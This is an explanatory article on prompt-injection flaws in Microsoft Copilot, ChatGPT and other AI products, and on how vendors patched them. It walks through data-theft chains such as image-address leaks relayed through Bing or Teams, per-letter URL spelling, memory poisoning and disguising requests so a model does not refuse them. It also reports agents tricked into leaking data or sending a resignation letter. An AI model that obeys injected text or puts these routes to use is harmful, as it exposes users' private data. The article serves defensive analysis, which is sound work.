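# Superficial and root-cause fixes for security flaws in AI products, and how vendors respond to outside reports

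## AI-integrated products and how their security flaws are reported

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Software companies now build these models into email, search, coding tools and web browsers, where the model reads a user's data or takes actions for the user. Such software is an AI-integrated product. Examples include Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's emails, chats and files, and OpenAI's browser ChatGPT Atlas.

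Like other software, these products have security flaws. Outside academics, independent researchers and security firms find many of them and report them to the company that makes the product (the vendor), which may fix the flaw or decline the report. Some fixes stop only the reported attack, while others remove the condition that made it possible. Telling them apart requires knowing how an AI-integrated product handles text.

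### One request through an email assistant

When an office worker asks an email assistant to summarise the week's messages about a budget, text crosses several trust boundaries before the assistant answers. A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted source to a more trusted part of the system.

The worker's request crosses the first boundary. The worker has logged in, so the product authorizes them to read this mailbox. The request still ranks below the system prompt, the developer's prewritten instructions on what the assistant should and shouldn't do.

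Ordinary code then searches the mailbox and selects messages that look relevant. Anyone who has the worker's address can send an email, so some of this text may come from a stranger. When the code copies the messages into the model's input, the stranger's words cross a second boundary, into the part of the product that determines what it does next. Most attacks that researchers report against email assistants enter at this step.

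The model now receives the system prompt, the request and the emails as a single stream of tokens, the words and word fragments it processes. Labels mark which parts came from the developer, the user or a search, but nothing isolates the parts from one another.

The model can request more information, such as a file mentioned in one of the emails, by writing a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a function and its inputs. Ordinary code reads this text and runs the function with the worker's permissions. This step is a third boundary because a stranger may have influenced the text that becomes a command.

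Last, the product displays the answer with its links and images, which is often unsafe. To show an image, a program has to request it from a web address. That address can contain data, so displaying the answer can send information to whoever runs the server. The fourth boundary is therefore between the model's output and the program that displays it.

### Indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection uses text to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in content the model reads, such as an email or a web page, so the attacker needs no access to the product. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, listed email as one delivery route, and demonstrated the attack against Microsoft's Bing Chat and code-completion tools. The paper argued that once a product retrieves outside text for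 its model, processing that text is much like running a stranger's program.

Three attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot closely follow the path just described. Simonovich (2026) published them in *ReLeak* in December 2026 for Cato Networks, a firm that sells security products. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), a malicious email sits unopened in the inbox until the user asks Copilot for something legitimate. Copilot retrieves the email along with other material, and private data then leaves for the attacker's server through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Copilot runs code in a sandbox, a sealed-off area with a documented block on outbound traffic, but the block failed. Security researchers call such attacks zero-click because the victim doesn't open or click on anything. Microsoft has patched all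 three, and Cato knows of no case of a real attacker using them.

Prompt injection can also cause harms other than theft. In December 2025 OpenAI described a security update to its Atlas browser agent, which it shipped after its own automated testing uncovered a new class of prompt injections. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* recounts one of OpenAI's demonstrations, in which the user wanted an out-of-office reply but a planted email led the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

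Criminals have started to try this too. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Barracuda, a firm that sells email security, found phishing emails aimed at both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant. Barracuda has a commercial interest in the threat, but it is also well placed to see such emails.

Models can follow commands that come from an email even though vendors train them not to. The labels in the input stream are supposed to determine how much authority each piece of text has. The system prompt outranks the user, and the model should use a retrieved email as information without obeying commands in it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the labels work that way inside the model. They built "role probes", small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate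 which role it assigns to a piece of text. They trained the probes on identical web text under different labels, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the labels.

The researchers then ran an ordinary conversation about gardening through gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as its reasoning at 85% with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% with the whole conversation under the user's label. The wrong label therefore made no difference, and the style of the writing determined the result. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probes showed the least confusion about roles and 70% of the time where they showed the most. That last result is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if the boundary existed in the labels and not in the model's processing.

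Newer models resist prompt injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when two extra layers of protection were on, one that scans incoming content and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without those layers, the attack success rate was 3.7%. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a later Anthropic release, reports a further improvement.

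How reassuring this is depends on how the models resist. Ye and colleagues distinguish a model that identifies the source of text, and so ignores commands in an email however the attacker phrases them, from a model that has learnt what known attacks look like. The second kind can score very well on a test and still fail against an unfamiliar attack. Even a 2% success rate is useful to an attacker who can send the same email to ten thousand inboxes.

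### The lethal trifecta

A successful injection does little damage if the model has nothing to steal and nowhere to send it. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, turned this observation into a rule of thumb that researchers now use widely. Data theft becomes possible, on this account, when one system combines three capabilities:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
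- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

The email assistant has all of them: the mailbox is private, strangers can write to it, and the product can load an image or send a message. Coding tools can have the same combination. Willison's example is a connector that links models to the code-hosting site GitHub. It could read private code and public issues, which anyone can file, and it could publish proposed changes, through which the private code could leak.

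The rule is useful because it identifies three places where a vendor can intervene. Vendors have clearly favoured channel restrictions, which limit the routes by which data can leave a product. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft since April 2023, and writes that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route out. OpenAI later offered ChatGPT users a channel restriction as a setting called Lockdown Mode. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed it because ordinary code enforces the limits, and an attacker can't persuade ordinary code to ignore them. OpenAI acknowledges in its own description that injections can still reach the model and distort its answers.

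The trifecta describes theft, so it doesn't cover cases like the resignation letter, where the agent needed only a stranger's text and the ability to send an email. A product that loses one of the three capabilities can still do things its user never asked for.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison also coined the term "prompt injection", naming it after SQL injection, one of the oldest and best-understood flaws in web software. Programs use SQL, a language, to give commands to databases. A carelessly written website builds its SQL command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed. A visitor who types SQL instead of a surname, for example, can then change the command and perhaps read or alter the whole database.

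The fix is to use a parameterised query. The program sends the database a fixed command containing a placeholder, and sends the visitor's text separately as the value for that placeholder. The database treats whatever the visitor types as a value, never as part of the command.

Prompt injection clearly resembles SQL injection. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future". By December 2025 the NCSC had changed its view. David C, its technical director for platforms research, called the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

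The argument is that a database handles commands and values differently, so engineers can enforce the difference with a parameterised query. A language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Training a model to prefer the developer's instructions, or marking which part of the text is data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. There may therefore never be an equivalent of the parameterised query for language models, and developers who expect one will build products whose safety depends on it.

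David C prefers to treat the model as a "confused deputy", an older security term for a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges can trick into using those privileges for them. Engineers can usually repair a classical confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". The sensible course is therefore to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what they can do, with safeguards that don't rely on a model. If a product cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

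Willison and David C disagree less than the NCSC's title suggests. Willison's name for the problem refers to its cause, the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, which the two flaws share. David C's objection is about the remedy, and OpenAI has conceded much the same point. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the company's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

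### The life of a report

An outsider who finds a flaw in one of these products usually reports it through a process that the software industry established well before language models. EchoLeak, an earlier zero-click attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot by the team behind ReLeak, went through this process in 2025.

The researcher first sends the vendor a private report that describes the flaw in enough detail to reproduce it. In January 2025, the security firm Aim Security found the EchoLeak vulnerability and reported it to Microsoft (SiliconANGLE, 2025). *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), Aim Security's own account, adds that the report went to the Microsoft Security Response Center and covered several attack chains.

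The next step is triage, the vendor's first assessment of whether the report is valid, how severe the flaw is and who should handle it. Many reports about AI go no further, partly because vendors and researchers disagree about whether prompt injection is itself a vulnerability or only a way of exploiting one. If a report does pass triage, the vendor commonly rates the flaw's severity with a CVSS score from 0 to 10, which reflects factors such as how easily an attacker can reach the flaw, whether the victim has to do anything, and how much harm can follow. EchoLeak scored 9.3, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration*.

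Engineers then write a fix. If the product runs on the vendor's own servers, the fix can reach everyone quickly because customers may have nothing to install. But outsiders can't inspect a change made on those servers, so they can only retry the attack or try a different one.

The flaw may also receive an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of identified vulnerabilities, so that everyone can refer to it by the same number, such as CVE-2025-32711 for EchoLeak. The researcher usually publishes the details last. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher keeps them private until a fix is ready or an agreed period has passed. Aim Security published EchoLeak in June 2025, about five months after reporting it and once Microsoft had dealt with it. Cato published ReLeak on 3 December 2026, after Microsoft's last patch on 15 November.

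### Superficial and root-cause fixes

This reporting process does not require a fix to address the root cause. A vendor can close a report, and a CVE entry can list the flaw as fixed, even if the fix blocks only the reported attack.

A superficial fix stops the reported attack or close copies of it but leaves in place the condition that made it possible. For example, a researcher might report an SQL injection flaw in a website's search box and include the text that triggered it. The developer then adds a rule that rejects searches containing that text. This blocks the researcher's example, but the site still inserts visitors' text directly into its SQL commands, so an attacker who words the input differently gets through. This second attack is called a variant, meaning a different attack that exploits the same condition.

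A root-cause fix removes the condition that made the attack possible, so variants of the attack fail too. On the same website, the developer would rewrite the search as a parameterised query. The developer would then no longer need a list of forbidden phrases, because nothing a visitor types can become part of the command. Many real fixes fall somewhere between a superficial fix and a root-cause fix.

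In AI-integrated products, a superficial fix is easy to write but a root-cause fix is hard. The obvious response to a malicious email is a content filter, a classifier or rule meant to recognise malicious text. Microsoft's Copilot already had defences against injected prompts when the EchoLeak email got past them. David C is wary of any filter that blocks known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A root-cause fix would have to come mostly from the ordinary code around the model. David C endorses a proposal that whenever the model reads text from an outside party, the product should cut the model's privileges to those it would give that party directly. After reading a stranger's email, for example, an assistant could do only what the product would let the stranger do.

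## Tracing a reported flaw to its cause

Whether a fix is superficial depends on what caused the flaw, and attacks on AI-integrated products rarely have a single cause. EchoLeak worked only because a malicious email got past a content filter, the model acted on it, the browser loaded an image automatically, and a Microsoft service passed the request on. Microsoft could have stopped the attack at any of these points and then closed the report.

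### The chain of links

One way to find the cause is to list the facts about the product that the attack depends on, such as "the browser loads images in an answer without asking the user". These facts are more useful here than the attacker's steps because the vendor can change only the product.

The most informative question about each link is what an attacker could still do if the vendor removed only that link. Removing any one link would stop the reported attack, so the answer has to cover other attacks: whether a stranger's text could still reach the model, what that text could make the model do, and whether data could leave some other way. If a small change to the attack would make it work again, removing the link is a superficial fix.

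It also matters who can change the link. That might be the product's developers, another team whose service the product relies on, the company that trained the model, or nobody at present. Searching earlier reports for the same link also helps. A link that keeps appearing is probably a condition that earlier fixes left in place, or one that the vendor removed from one product but not from a similar one.

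Deciding how broadly to word a link in the causal chain takes some judgement. "An image loads before the page cleans the answer" describes one bug in one page, while "The model's answer can make the browser contact a server" covers that bug and many others. The narrow wording is useful for showing an engineer what to repair, and the broad wording for searching earlier reports.

### SearchLeak, link by link

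Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, which looks through a company's emails, meetings and files. Varonis sells data security software. In its demonstration the victim clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft address, and the attacker's server receives the subject line of an email, which might contain a login code. The chain has three links:

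- The address parameter. A web address can carry extra values, called parameters, after the name of the page. Copilot Search has one for search queries, and it passed the contents to the model as a prompt, which ran as soon as the page opened.
- The early image load. Microsoft had anticipated that an answer might contain web code, so the page converted each finished answer into harmless plain text. But the browser displays an answer while the model is still writing it, so an image could load before the conversion happened.
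- The Bing relay. The page gives the browser an allowlist, a list of sites from which it may load images. The attacker's server isn't on the list, but Bing is, and Bing's image search fetches pictures from whatever address it receives. The browser contacted Bing, and Bing then contacted the attacker's server using an address that contained the stolen text.

Varonis points out that the attack needs every one of these links, so Microsoft could have closed the report by fixing any one of them.

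If Microsoft had removed only the address parameter, clicking the link would have done nothing, but an attacker could have tried to deliver the same instructions by email, and the routes for sending data out would have remained open. Something close to this happened later. One of the emailed ReLeak attacks that Simonovich published sent its image request through Bing. According to AIAIAI.FYI, Microsoft released the first ReLeak patch on 17 September, three months after Varonis had described SearchLeak as patched. Some route through Bing therefore seems to have remained open after the SearchLeak fix, though it may not have used the same Bing feature.

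If Microsoft had removed only the early image load, the stranger's prompt would still run with the victim's access to company data. It could search the mailbox and give the victim a misleading answer. It might also send data out another way, because browsers fetch more than images. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a security researcher's write-up of a conference talk, describes a Microsoft 365 Copilot feature that previews web pages. The feature stripped out image tags, but a style sheet, the code that sets a page's appearance, could still load a background picture or a font. The allowlist for fonts was even looser than the one for images, and private data could leave in a font's address. Microsoft fixed this in March 2026.

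Removing only the Bing relay would make the browser refuse the request, but only until an attacker found another site on the allowlist that fetches addresses on demand. EchoLeak had already used Microsoft Teams this way. Ravia's EchoLeak write-up printed the allowlist, which had roughly thirty addresses and included bing.com, a year before Varonis published an attack that used that site. If Microsoft had checked which other sites on the list could act as a relay, it might have found the SearchLeak exit in 2025.

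The three links also have different owners. The developers of Copilot Search control the address parameter and could make the page wait until the user presses Enter. Whoever builds the page that displays answers controls the early image load, and Varonis recommends that the page clean each piece of text as it appears. Copilot's developers could close the Bing relay by taking Bing off the allowlist, or Bing's developers could close it by restricting what the image search fetches. Customers can't change any of the three, and Varonis can only suggest that they watch for suspicious Copilot links and be careful about clicking.

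The attack also depended on the prompt having access to everything the victim could read, which Varonis's chain leaves out. The chain rightly includes no mistake by the model. In EchoLeak, the model followed instructions in an email that it should have treated as information. In SearchLeak, the product gave the model a stranger's text as if the user had typed it, and a model that follows its user's instructions would be expected to comply. Training the model to ignore instructions in emails would have made no difference. The address parameter can therefore be fixed in ordinary code, by never running a prompt that the user hasn't submitted. Some risk would remain, because people may press Enter without reading what is in the box.

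Severity scores are little help in finding causes. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026), Microsoft gave SearchLeak a medium CVSS score of 6.5, partly because the victim has to click. But the data left in almost the same way as in EchoLeak, which scored 9.3. An engineer who put off the lower-scoring report would therefore also delay work on a route that had already appeared in a critical flaw.

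### Links that recur across Copilot attacks

SearchLeak has steps in common with three other attacks on Microsoft's assistants. EchoLeak, from 2025, is the most similar in how it gets data out. Its author, Ravia, worded the malicious email as if it were addressed to a human reader, and the content filter missed it. Copilot was supposed to remove outside links and images from its answers, but the code recognised only one of the ways to write them. Ravia also found two relays that got data past the allowlist. The one through SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, required the victim to accept an invitation, but the one through Teams required no action from the victim.

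*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) gives the fullest account of what Microsoft changed in response, though it relies only on public material and includes no experiments. It reports that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked style of link from incoming outside emails, and that new options can keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers in some contexts. Stripping one style of link is a narrow fix for the reported attack, and attackers can easily work around it if another style exists. Keeping outside messages away from the model protects against much more, but answers may then lack something the user needed.

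Reddy and Gujral also drew up a grid of which defences should stop which parts of EchoLeak, which is the removal question in reverse. The answer can change with the wording. They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects, but in the grid they mark a very similar measure as failing to stop the data from leaving. This is probably because the text covers the whole attack, while the grid covers only whether the data gets out. They also expect a strict allowlist to stop the leak, which is right only if no site on the list will relay the data.

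The other two attacks affected Copilot Personal, Microsoft's free assistant for consumers. In Varonis' *Reprompt*, published in January 2026, a parameter in the web address again supplied a prompt that ran immediately. The attack sent data out through Copilot's ability to fetch web pages. A safeguard removed private data from the addresses Copilot fetched, but only on the first request, so a repeated request went through. Varonis suspects that Microsoft had limited the check for speed. The security firms Tenable and LayerX had already described the same kind of address parameter in their research, Tenable in ChatGPT and LayerX in the AI search product Perplexity.

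Varonis' *CoSnitch* (August 2026) describes a similar attack in which the usual parameter only filled in the text box, and a second, undocumented parameter made the prompt run. Varonis learnt about the second parameter by asking Copilot why a web address couldn't run a prompt by itself, because Copilot's refusals contained the technical details. *CoSnitch* also describes a separate flaw that let a malicious web page write instructions into Copilot's long-term memory when a user asked Copilot to summarise the page. The instructions stayed there until the user deleted them.

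| Attack | Product | How the attacker's text got in | How data got out | What Microsoft changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (2025) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email that Copilot retrieved (also in ReLeak) | Image address relayed through Teams (similar relay in SearchLeak) | Reddy and Gujral report stripping of some links and images, and options to exclude outside messages |
| Reprompt (January 2026) | Copilot Personal | Prompt in a web address (also in SearchLeak and CoSnitch) | Copilot's web fetching (also in CoSnitch) | A patch; Varonis gives no details |
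| SearchLeak (June 2026) | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise | Prompt in a web address (also in Reprompt and CoSnitch) | Image address relayed through Bing (also in ReLeak) | A patch; Varonis does not identify which link it removed |
| CoSnitch (August 2026) | Copilot Personal | Prompt in a web address plus a second parameter (first part also in Reprompt and SearchLeak) | Copilot's web fetching (also in Reprompt) | A patch on Microsoft's servers; the change is not public |

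SearchLeak combines Reprompt's way in with a way of getting data out much like EchoLeak's. One of the ReLeak attacks combines EchoLeak's way in with SearchLeak's way of getting data out. Apart from the early image load, every part of SearchLeak had appeared in a published report by January 2026. This is a good reason to treat each part of an attack as a problem in its own right, even when the attack that exposed it no longer works.

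The recurrence partly reflects who was looking. Varonis found three of these four attacks, and the team behind EchoLeak also found ReLeak. Researchers naturally retry what has worked before, and both firms have products to sell. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made". The repeated links are stronger evidence for that than Cato's verdict, because each worked on a live product.

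### One brand, many products

When Varonis published Reprompt, it said the attack didn't affect companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot. That statement covered only the complete attack, though readers could easily have taken it to mean that the address parameter was safe too. Varonis later tried the parameter in the enterprise product and was surprised that it worked, because companies are supposed to have extra protections.

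Embrace The Red gives several reasons why a fix may not carry over. Microsoft uses the name Copilot for more than 80 products. Within Microsoft 365 Copilot, the allowlist depends on the site that hosts the assistant, so the Excel version may block an address that the Word version allows. The versions also have different tools. The Outlook version had no long-term memory when the researcher last checked, so an attack that plants false memories would have had nowhere to store them.

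A report that Microsoft has "fixed Copilot" should therefore name the product and, preferably, the site where someone retested it. Reports that a product is unaffected need the same caution. The United Nations University (UNU) notes that CoSnitch didn't affect the enterprise product, but this means only that the CoSnitch chain as a whole didn't work there.

Two attacks on Copilot's memory both relied on Copilot saving memories without asking the user. Embrace The Red had shown that an uploaded file could write to the memory of consumer Copilot, and Microsoft reported a fix on 6 December 2025. That month, Varonis reported CoSnitch, an attack in which a web page could do the same. Varonis may have run its test before the fix arrived, so its report doesn't prove that the fix failed. But the researcher behind Embrace The Red suspected that Microsoft had fixed memory in the enterprise product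 with more training and more filtering of incoming content. If the consumer fix was similar, Copilot would still have saved memories without asking.

### The reported February fix to CoSnitch

Famesystems' *CoSnitch* (2026) reports that Microsoft quietly made a partial fix in February 2026, six months before the full one. If true, this would be a clear example of a vendor patching one step of an attack while leaving the attack possible. It would also help explain why the address parameter ran a prompt automatically in Reprompt but only filled in the text box in CoSnitch.

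The February fix is best treated as unconfirmed because the evidence for it is thin. Famesystems gives no source for the fix and doesn't describe the change. It also names the affected product as Microsoft 365 Copilot, whereas Varonis and UNU name Copilot Personal. Varonis's account mentions only the December report and the patches of 18 August. Kantra (2026), in *Microsoft patches a Copilot flaw that let one click steal your data*, calls the August patch a "final fix", which could imply an earlier partial fix but could also mean the end of a long wait.

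The dates don't fit well with the idea that Microsoft's patch for Reprompt disabled the automatic prompt and CoSnitch then got round the patch. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, but BeyondMachines dates the Reprompt patch to 13 January 2026. Microsoft may have changed the parameter before the official patch date, or Varonis may have updated its description before publication. Without knowing which, nobody can fairly cite CoSnitch as proof that the Reprompt fix was superficial.

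The details of the August fix are also unknown. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* speculates that Microsoft told Copilot to stop explaining its safeguards. That change alone would be superficial, because Varonis used Copilot's explanations to discover the flaw, but the attack doesn't depend on them. Anyone who already knew about the undocumented parameter could still use it to run prompts. Disabling the parameter would prevent that, but a malicious web page could still write to Copilot's memory, because that flaw doesn't require the parameter.

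### Thacker and Miessler on the root cause

In all of these chains, a model followed instructions that a stranger wrote. People disagree about whether that is the flaw itself or only a way to reach it, and the answer also affects which fixes count as root-cause fixes.

Joseph Thacker, in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, argues that injection is usually a delivery mechanism. Thacker hunts for bugs in return for payment and estimates that in about 95% of cases the real flaw is what the application lets the model do after an injection. The figure is an impression, not a count. His examples all involve an assistant that reads email:

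- If the assistant leaks data by displaying an image, the developer should block outside images or ask the user before loading them.
- If it leaks data by sending an email, the user should have to approve each outgoing message.
- If it leaks data by fetching a web page, the developer could remove web access, require approval, or let the assistant open only addresses that the user supplied.

One malicious email could trigger any of the three, but each needs a separate fix. Thacker also recommends telling the model to ignore instructions in outside content, but doesn't consider this a complete fix because attackers can usually get past it.

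Daniel Miessler (2025), in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, replies that a weakness is still a vulnerability when nobody can repair it. By analogy, the Pope accepts the danger of walking among crowds as part of his job, but anyone assessing the risk would still count it as a weakness. Miessler also notes that the industry has long classified SQL injection as a vulnerability, though he accepts that language models lack its remedy. He worries that engineers who regard confusing data with instructions as simply how models work will stop looking for designs that avoid it, such as a way of signing genuine instructions.

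By Thacker's reasoning, Microsoft could fix the root cause of SearchLeak by stopping the page from running prompts automatically, cleaning the answer as it appears, and taking relays off the allowlist. Miessler's view implies that the last two are mitigations, because they limit what an injection can do but leave the model just as easy to mislead. A root-cause fix would have to separate instructions from data, and no patch for these four attacks is known to have done that.

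Which approach works better depends on the attack. A model that could reliably tell instructions from data would have stopped EchoLeak and every variant that starts with an email, including those that cause harm without stealing anything. Closing the Teams relay would have blocked only one route for getting data out. For SearchLeak, Thacker's approach finds a cause that Miessler's would miss, because the product presented a stranger's text as the user's own request. Even a model that could tell instructions from data would probably have followed that text. Signed instructions would have helped only if the signature proved that the user had submitted the prompt.

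Official records don't settle the matter. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the CVE entry Microsoft assigned to EchoLeak puts the flaw in a general category for injection, which fits Miessler's view. But the entry's title, "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", describes the result, as Thacker would prefer.

Both positions fit within the causal chain. Injection is one link, which the company training the model can weaken but nobody can yet remove. The application's permissions are other links, which the product's developers can change now. Judging a fix then means identifying the link it removed, and a vendor can't dismiss a report merely because one link has no known fix.

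Thacker acknowledges that changing a model's permissions can't fix every flaw. He imagines a model that reads security logs and raises an alarm when it finds an attack. An intruder who can write to the logs could insert text that stops the model from raising the alarm. This could do harm even if the model had no special permissions, and having a person check every log would defeat the purpose of the product. In this case, Thacker agrees that the injection is the vulnerability, and that developers can only reduce the risk and accept the rest.

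Thacker and Miessler also largely agree on what a bug report should contain. Thacker complains that companies reject reports as duplicates because each contains the words "prompt injection", even when the bugs need different fixes. He asks researchers to name the specific fault, such as unauthorised email sending. Miessler concedes that reports to bug bounty programmes need to describe a specific attack and its consequences, because the programmes exist to fix particular problems. He says a company's wider security team should keep track of the underlying weakness.

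## Working out what a fix removes

A causal chain shows where a vendor can intervene. How much a fix achieves depends on what it stops an attacker from doing, and fixes fall into five rough grades by that measure.

| Fix | What the attacker loses | What still works | Cost to users | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation warning | Nothing, unless users follow the advice | The reported attack and all its variants | Constant supervision, or doing without a feature | The warning, and that the attack still works |
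| Content filter | Wordings the filter recognises | Reworded or encoded versions | Some harmless material disappears | Whether a given attempt fails, but not why |
| Channel restriction | A route for getting data out | Other routes, permitted addresses, and harm that needs no route | Missing images, warnings, pages that won't open | Sometimes the rule itself |
| Removal of a capability | Every attack that needs the capability | Attacks that use something else | The feature | That the feature has gone |
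| Redesign | The power of a stranger's text to trigger protected actions | Attacks through gaps in the separation | Often a slower or less flexible product | Behaviour only, unless the vendor publishes the design |

### Examples of each grade

Zenity Labs, a security firm, showed that a support ticket could make the coding tool Cursor send a secret access token to an outsider. Willison quotes Cursor's reply, which called this a known issue and advised users to review each connector and use only those that read trusted content. That advice is hard to follow with support tickets, which come from strangers. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Anthropic's documentation for Claude's network access advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did something unexpected. But a leak may not be visible to the user. In *Silent Egress* (2026), a set of experiments on an agent that previews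 web addresses, checks of the agent's visible answer missed 95% of the successful leaks.

Disguising an attack can get it past a filter, as in EchoLeak, and can also keep a model from refusing it. Models often refuse a plain request to steal credentials, so Zenity's ticket described what a token looks like without mentioning one. Telling the model to keep a secret has a similar weakness. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), attacks that presented the leak as part of the model's task succeeded 31.9% of the time when the model had a confidentiality instruction and 38.1% without one, a difference that could be chance.

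Channel restrictions vary much more in quality. Many rely on an allowlist, which can fail even without a relay like the one in SearchLeak. Willison describes two cases from 2025 and early 2026. The email assistant Superhuman allowed images from a Google site that also hosts Google Forms, and a form will record data sent to it in a web address. Salesforce's list included a site whose registration had expired, so the researchers registered it themselves. Salesforce corrected the list and added a second control on the links its agent may produce. A product can also lose data through software it doesn't control. PromptArmor, another security firm, warns that messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch a preview of any link an agent posts, before anyone clicks. The strictest restrictions make a product much less useful, which is presumably why OpenAI made Lockdown Mode optional.

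Redesigns can also have gaps. *HackedGPT*, a November 2025 report from Tenable, which sells security software, found that ChatGPT uses a separate model to read web pages. That model has no access to the user's stored memories, so a malicious page could mislead it without reaching anything private. But its answer went into the conversation, which the main model then read, so text from a malicious page could still reach the main model. Tenable got the separate model to end its answer with instructions, and the main model followed them.

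### The ChatGPT leak, from 2023 to 2025

One flaw in ChatGPT received several of these fixes in less than three years. An injected instruction could make ChatGPT display an image from the attacker's server, with part of the conversation in the image's address. Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who writes Embrace The Red, reported this to OpenAI on 9 April 2023. OpenAI triaged the report as "won't fix", according to his *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*.

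Rehberger had reported the same problem in Microsoft's Bing Chat a day earlier, and Microsoft was the first vendor to address it. On 15 June it told him it had a fix. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* found that the page now sent the browser a Content Security Policy, the kind of allowlist that SearchLeak later bypassed. The policy allowed images only from four Bing sites. Anyone could read it in their browser and work out what it allowed.

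The policy took away the attacker's choice of server, provided that none of the four sites would pass a request on, but it didn't stop Bing Chat from obeying a stranger's text. It covered only images. In Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, Rehberger describes a later attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that hid stolen data in invisible characters. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Exposes User Data Risks* reports that Microsoft first rated the flaw low severity and patched it by July 2024.

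OpenAI's first fix, in December 2023, worked differently. Before loading an image, the ChatGPT website sent the address to an OpenAI server to check whether it was safe. This check, called url_safe, could allow images from anywhere on the web, which is better for users than a list of four sites. But the rule was secret, so Rehberger could only test it by trying addresses. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes a test with 36 addresses on his own site, one for each letter and digit. Nine passed, including the one for "a" but not the one for "d", for no reason he could see.

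The check also had to be built into each app separately. The iPhone app didn't have it, so the original attack still worked there. Rehberger later found the same gap in the Mac app. He suggested moving the check to OpenAI's servers, where it would cover every app.

OpenAI changed the address check several times in 2025, once after Tenable reported that an address parameter let a link run a prompt in ChatGPT. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), OpenAI's first fix reached all users on 30 April, but the problem was still there on 6 May. On 11 July OpenAI said it had improved the address check and restricted the automatic submission of prompts, using information from the browser about where the visitor had come from. The July change therefore addressed both how an attacker's prompt could get in and how data could get out.

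Tenable also found that the check always approved bing.com. Bing's search results use forwarding links on that site, so any page in Bing's index had an approved address that led to it. An attacker couldn't add data to these links, so Tenable had Bing index one page for each letter, and ChatGPT spelt out the data by loading the matching pages in order.

### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

Meanwhile OpenAI had given ChatGPT new ways to fetch web pages. Deep Research, an agent that spends up to half an hour gathering material for a report, could read a user's Gmail and open web pages from OpenAI's servers. Radware's *ShadowLeak* showed that a malicious email could make the agent send personal details from the mailbox to an attacker. Radware sells security products, including protection for agents.

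The firm saw no restriction on these requests comparable to url_safe. Some attempts failed, apparently because of softer safeguards, and the agent wouldn't put raw personal data in a URL. When the researchers had the model encode the data first, the attack worked every time. A filter that looks for names and addresses won't find them in encoded text. The victim's employer couldn't see the leak either, because the traffic never crossed its network.

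Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the firm, and acknowledged it on 3 September. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so it could open an address exactly as it found it but could not add anything to it.

This rule is much better than a filter because it doesn't depend on recognising private data, but the attacker could still supply the addresses. In ZombieAgent, the malicious email listed a ready-made address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT leaked the data by opening them one at a time. Rehberger had demonstrated a small version of this against url_safe in December 2023, long before OpenAI introduced the rule.

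Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September. Bugcrowd, which receives reports for OpenAI, reproduced it four days later. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, but Radware doesn't say what changed.

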